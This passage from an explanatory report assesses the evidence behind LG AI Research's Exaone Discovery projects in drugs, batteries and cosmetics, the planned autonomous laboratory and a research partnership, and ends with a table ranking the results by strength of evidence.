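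The partners had begun designing the drug by August, and in September 황 listed it as still in development. They have not announced a candidate, an animal test or the target protein. It is also uncertain how much of the work is part of Exaone Discovery. Kim calls the tool "EXAONE Agent AI", though 황 mentions the project in an account of LG's scientific work that begins with Exaone Discovery. A peptide of ten amino acids has about 80 non-hydrogen atoms, far more than the small molecules behind the prediction method LG has linked to the platform, so LG very likely uses other models for this project.

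Kim's article also covers NGeneBio, which has started a clinical trial of software that predicts a lung-cancer mutation from tissue images. The software uses Exaone Path, a different LG model, and isn't a result of Exaone Discovery.

#### How far a drug candidate has to go

For comparison, another company, Insilico Medicine, used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to choose the protein to block and another to design the molecule. Insilico says its chemists made fewer than 80 molecules before settling on a candidate around the beginning of 2021.

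In June 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the results of a mid-stage trial in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the lowest dose as on the placebo and somewhat more common on the higher doses. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

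That is encouraging, and among the best evidence so far that AI can help design a useful drug. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the averages are imprecise. Plausible values for the highest dose ranged from 11 to 186 millilitres. Insilico still needed larger and longer trials to show that the drug works.

Getting from a chosen candidate to these results took more than four years. If LG and D&D Pharmatech chose a peptide in mid-2027 and kept the same pace, they would publish comparable results in late 2031. Most candidates fail, usually because they are unsafe or don't help patients enough, and designing them faster does little to prevent either problem. Rhamsydil has a much shorter route to market as a Korean cosmetic, which is probably why it is ahead.

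### Batteries and semiconductors

LG AI Research lists battery and semiconductor materials among the uses of Exaone Discovery, but it has not named a material or customer or reported a test result in either field. Neither the lithium-sulphur electrolyte search that LG described in 2022 nor the battery additive in its 2023 demonstration has led to an announced product.

LG AI Research says it has solved roughly 100 industrial problems since 2020, and 황 lists the prediction of battery life and capacity among them. Predicting how long an existing battery will last is useful to a manufacturer, but it doesn't produce a new material.

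Results in this field may also take a long time to appear. If the platform proposed a good electrolyte tomorrow, a laboratory would still have to make it, build cells with it, and charge and discharge them until they wore out. At six hours per cycle, 500 cycles take 125 days, and a carmaker will want many more, at different temperatures and in full-size cells. LG's battery and chemical companies would also have commercial reasons to keep a promising electrolyte secret. The lack of news is therefore only weak evidence that the work has failed, though it is no reason to think it has succeeded.

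"Semiconductor materials" is an even vaguer term. It covers everything from the light-sensitive coatings chipmakers use to print circuits to the glues and films in the finished chip package, and LG has not said which it is working on.

### The autonomous laboratory

All these projects depend on people to make and test what the AI proposes. LG wants robots to take over much of that work in its planned autonomous laboratory. Park Je-seop of LG Chem expects the model to cover a wider range of chemistry with each round of experiments.

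The laboratory was due to start at the end of 2026. LG had not announced by 5 December that it was running, but it was not yet late. It is also unclear how much of the laboratory will be running at first, because Hwang describes a system that does everything from design to experiment as a long-term plan. LG may begin with a few reactions that suit its robots and add others later.

Lim Jong-gu, who leads a technology team at GS Caltex, said that the main value goes beyond automating a process and lies in capturing skilled researchers' insight in digital form. This may be hard, since a good chemist notices things that no one thought to record, such as an odd colour or a solid that sticks to the glass.

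A robot also has to identify correctly what it has made. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its autonomous laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new. If LG's laboratory made similar mistakes, the AI would learn from wrong results and base its next experiments on them. Careful human checks would be worth the time, at least at first.

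### The agreement with the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology

On 11 November 2026, LG AI Research signed a memorandum of understanding with a national laboratory. According to 구, the main aim is to use Exaone Discovery in the laboratory's research. The AI will propose candidates, the laboratory's chemists will test them, and the partners will look for a way to improve the model with the results. They also plan to build an AI assistant for researchers, look for new projects that combine chemistry with AI, and agree on standard formats for research data before a new Korean law on such data takes effect in June 2027.

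Lim Woohyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said at the signing that a candidate proposed by AI becomes valuable to researchers only after experiments confirm it. He expects the partnership to speed up discovery and raise its success rate. The success rate would be more informative than the speed, but LG has never published one for Exaone Discovery.

The agreement could provide that number. The institute doesn't sell cosmetics or cooling fluids, and its chemists have less reason than LG's to hide a failure. But the agreement, as 구 reports it, doesn't commit the partners to publishing their results. A memorandum of this kind is usually a statement of intent, and the partners haven't announced a budget, a first material or a deadline. They have agreed to set up a working group to check progress regularly.

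### The results by strength of evidence

The table is ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest, as of early December 2026. The order of the first two is debatable, because LG has published no measurements for either.

| Result | What AI did | What people did | Best public evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhamsydil | Screened candidates and picked one | Tested it for hair-loss prevention, method unpublished | Congress presentation and a sample | In preparation for sale |
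| Cooling fluid | Recommended candidates | Produced a sample; any tests unpublished | A sample and reports of a proof of concept | In development |
| Unnamed cosmetic ingredient | Helped to improve solubility and safety | Not described | A post by an LG researcher | Unknown |
| Oral peptide for obesity | Designing peptides | Will make and test them | A signed agreement | Design |
| Battery and semiconductor materials | Not described | Not described | LG's list of uses | Unknown |
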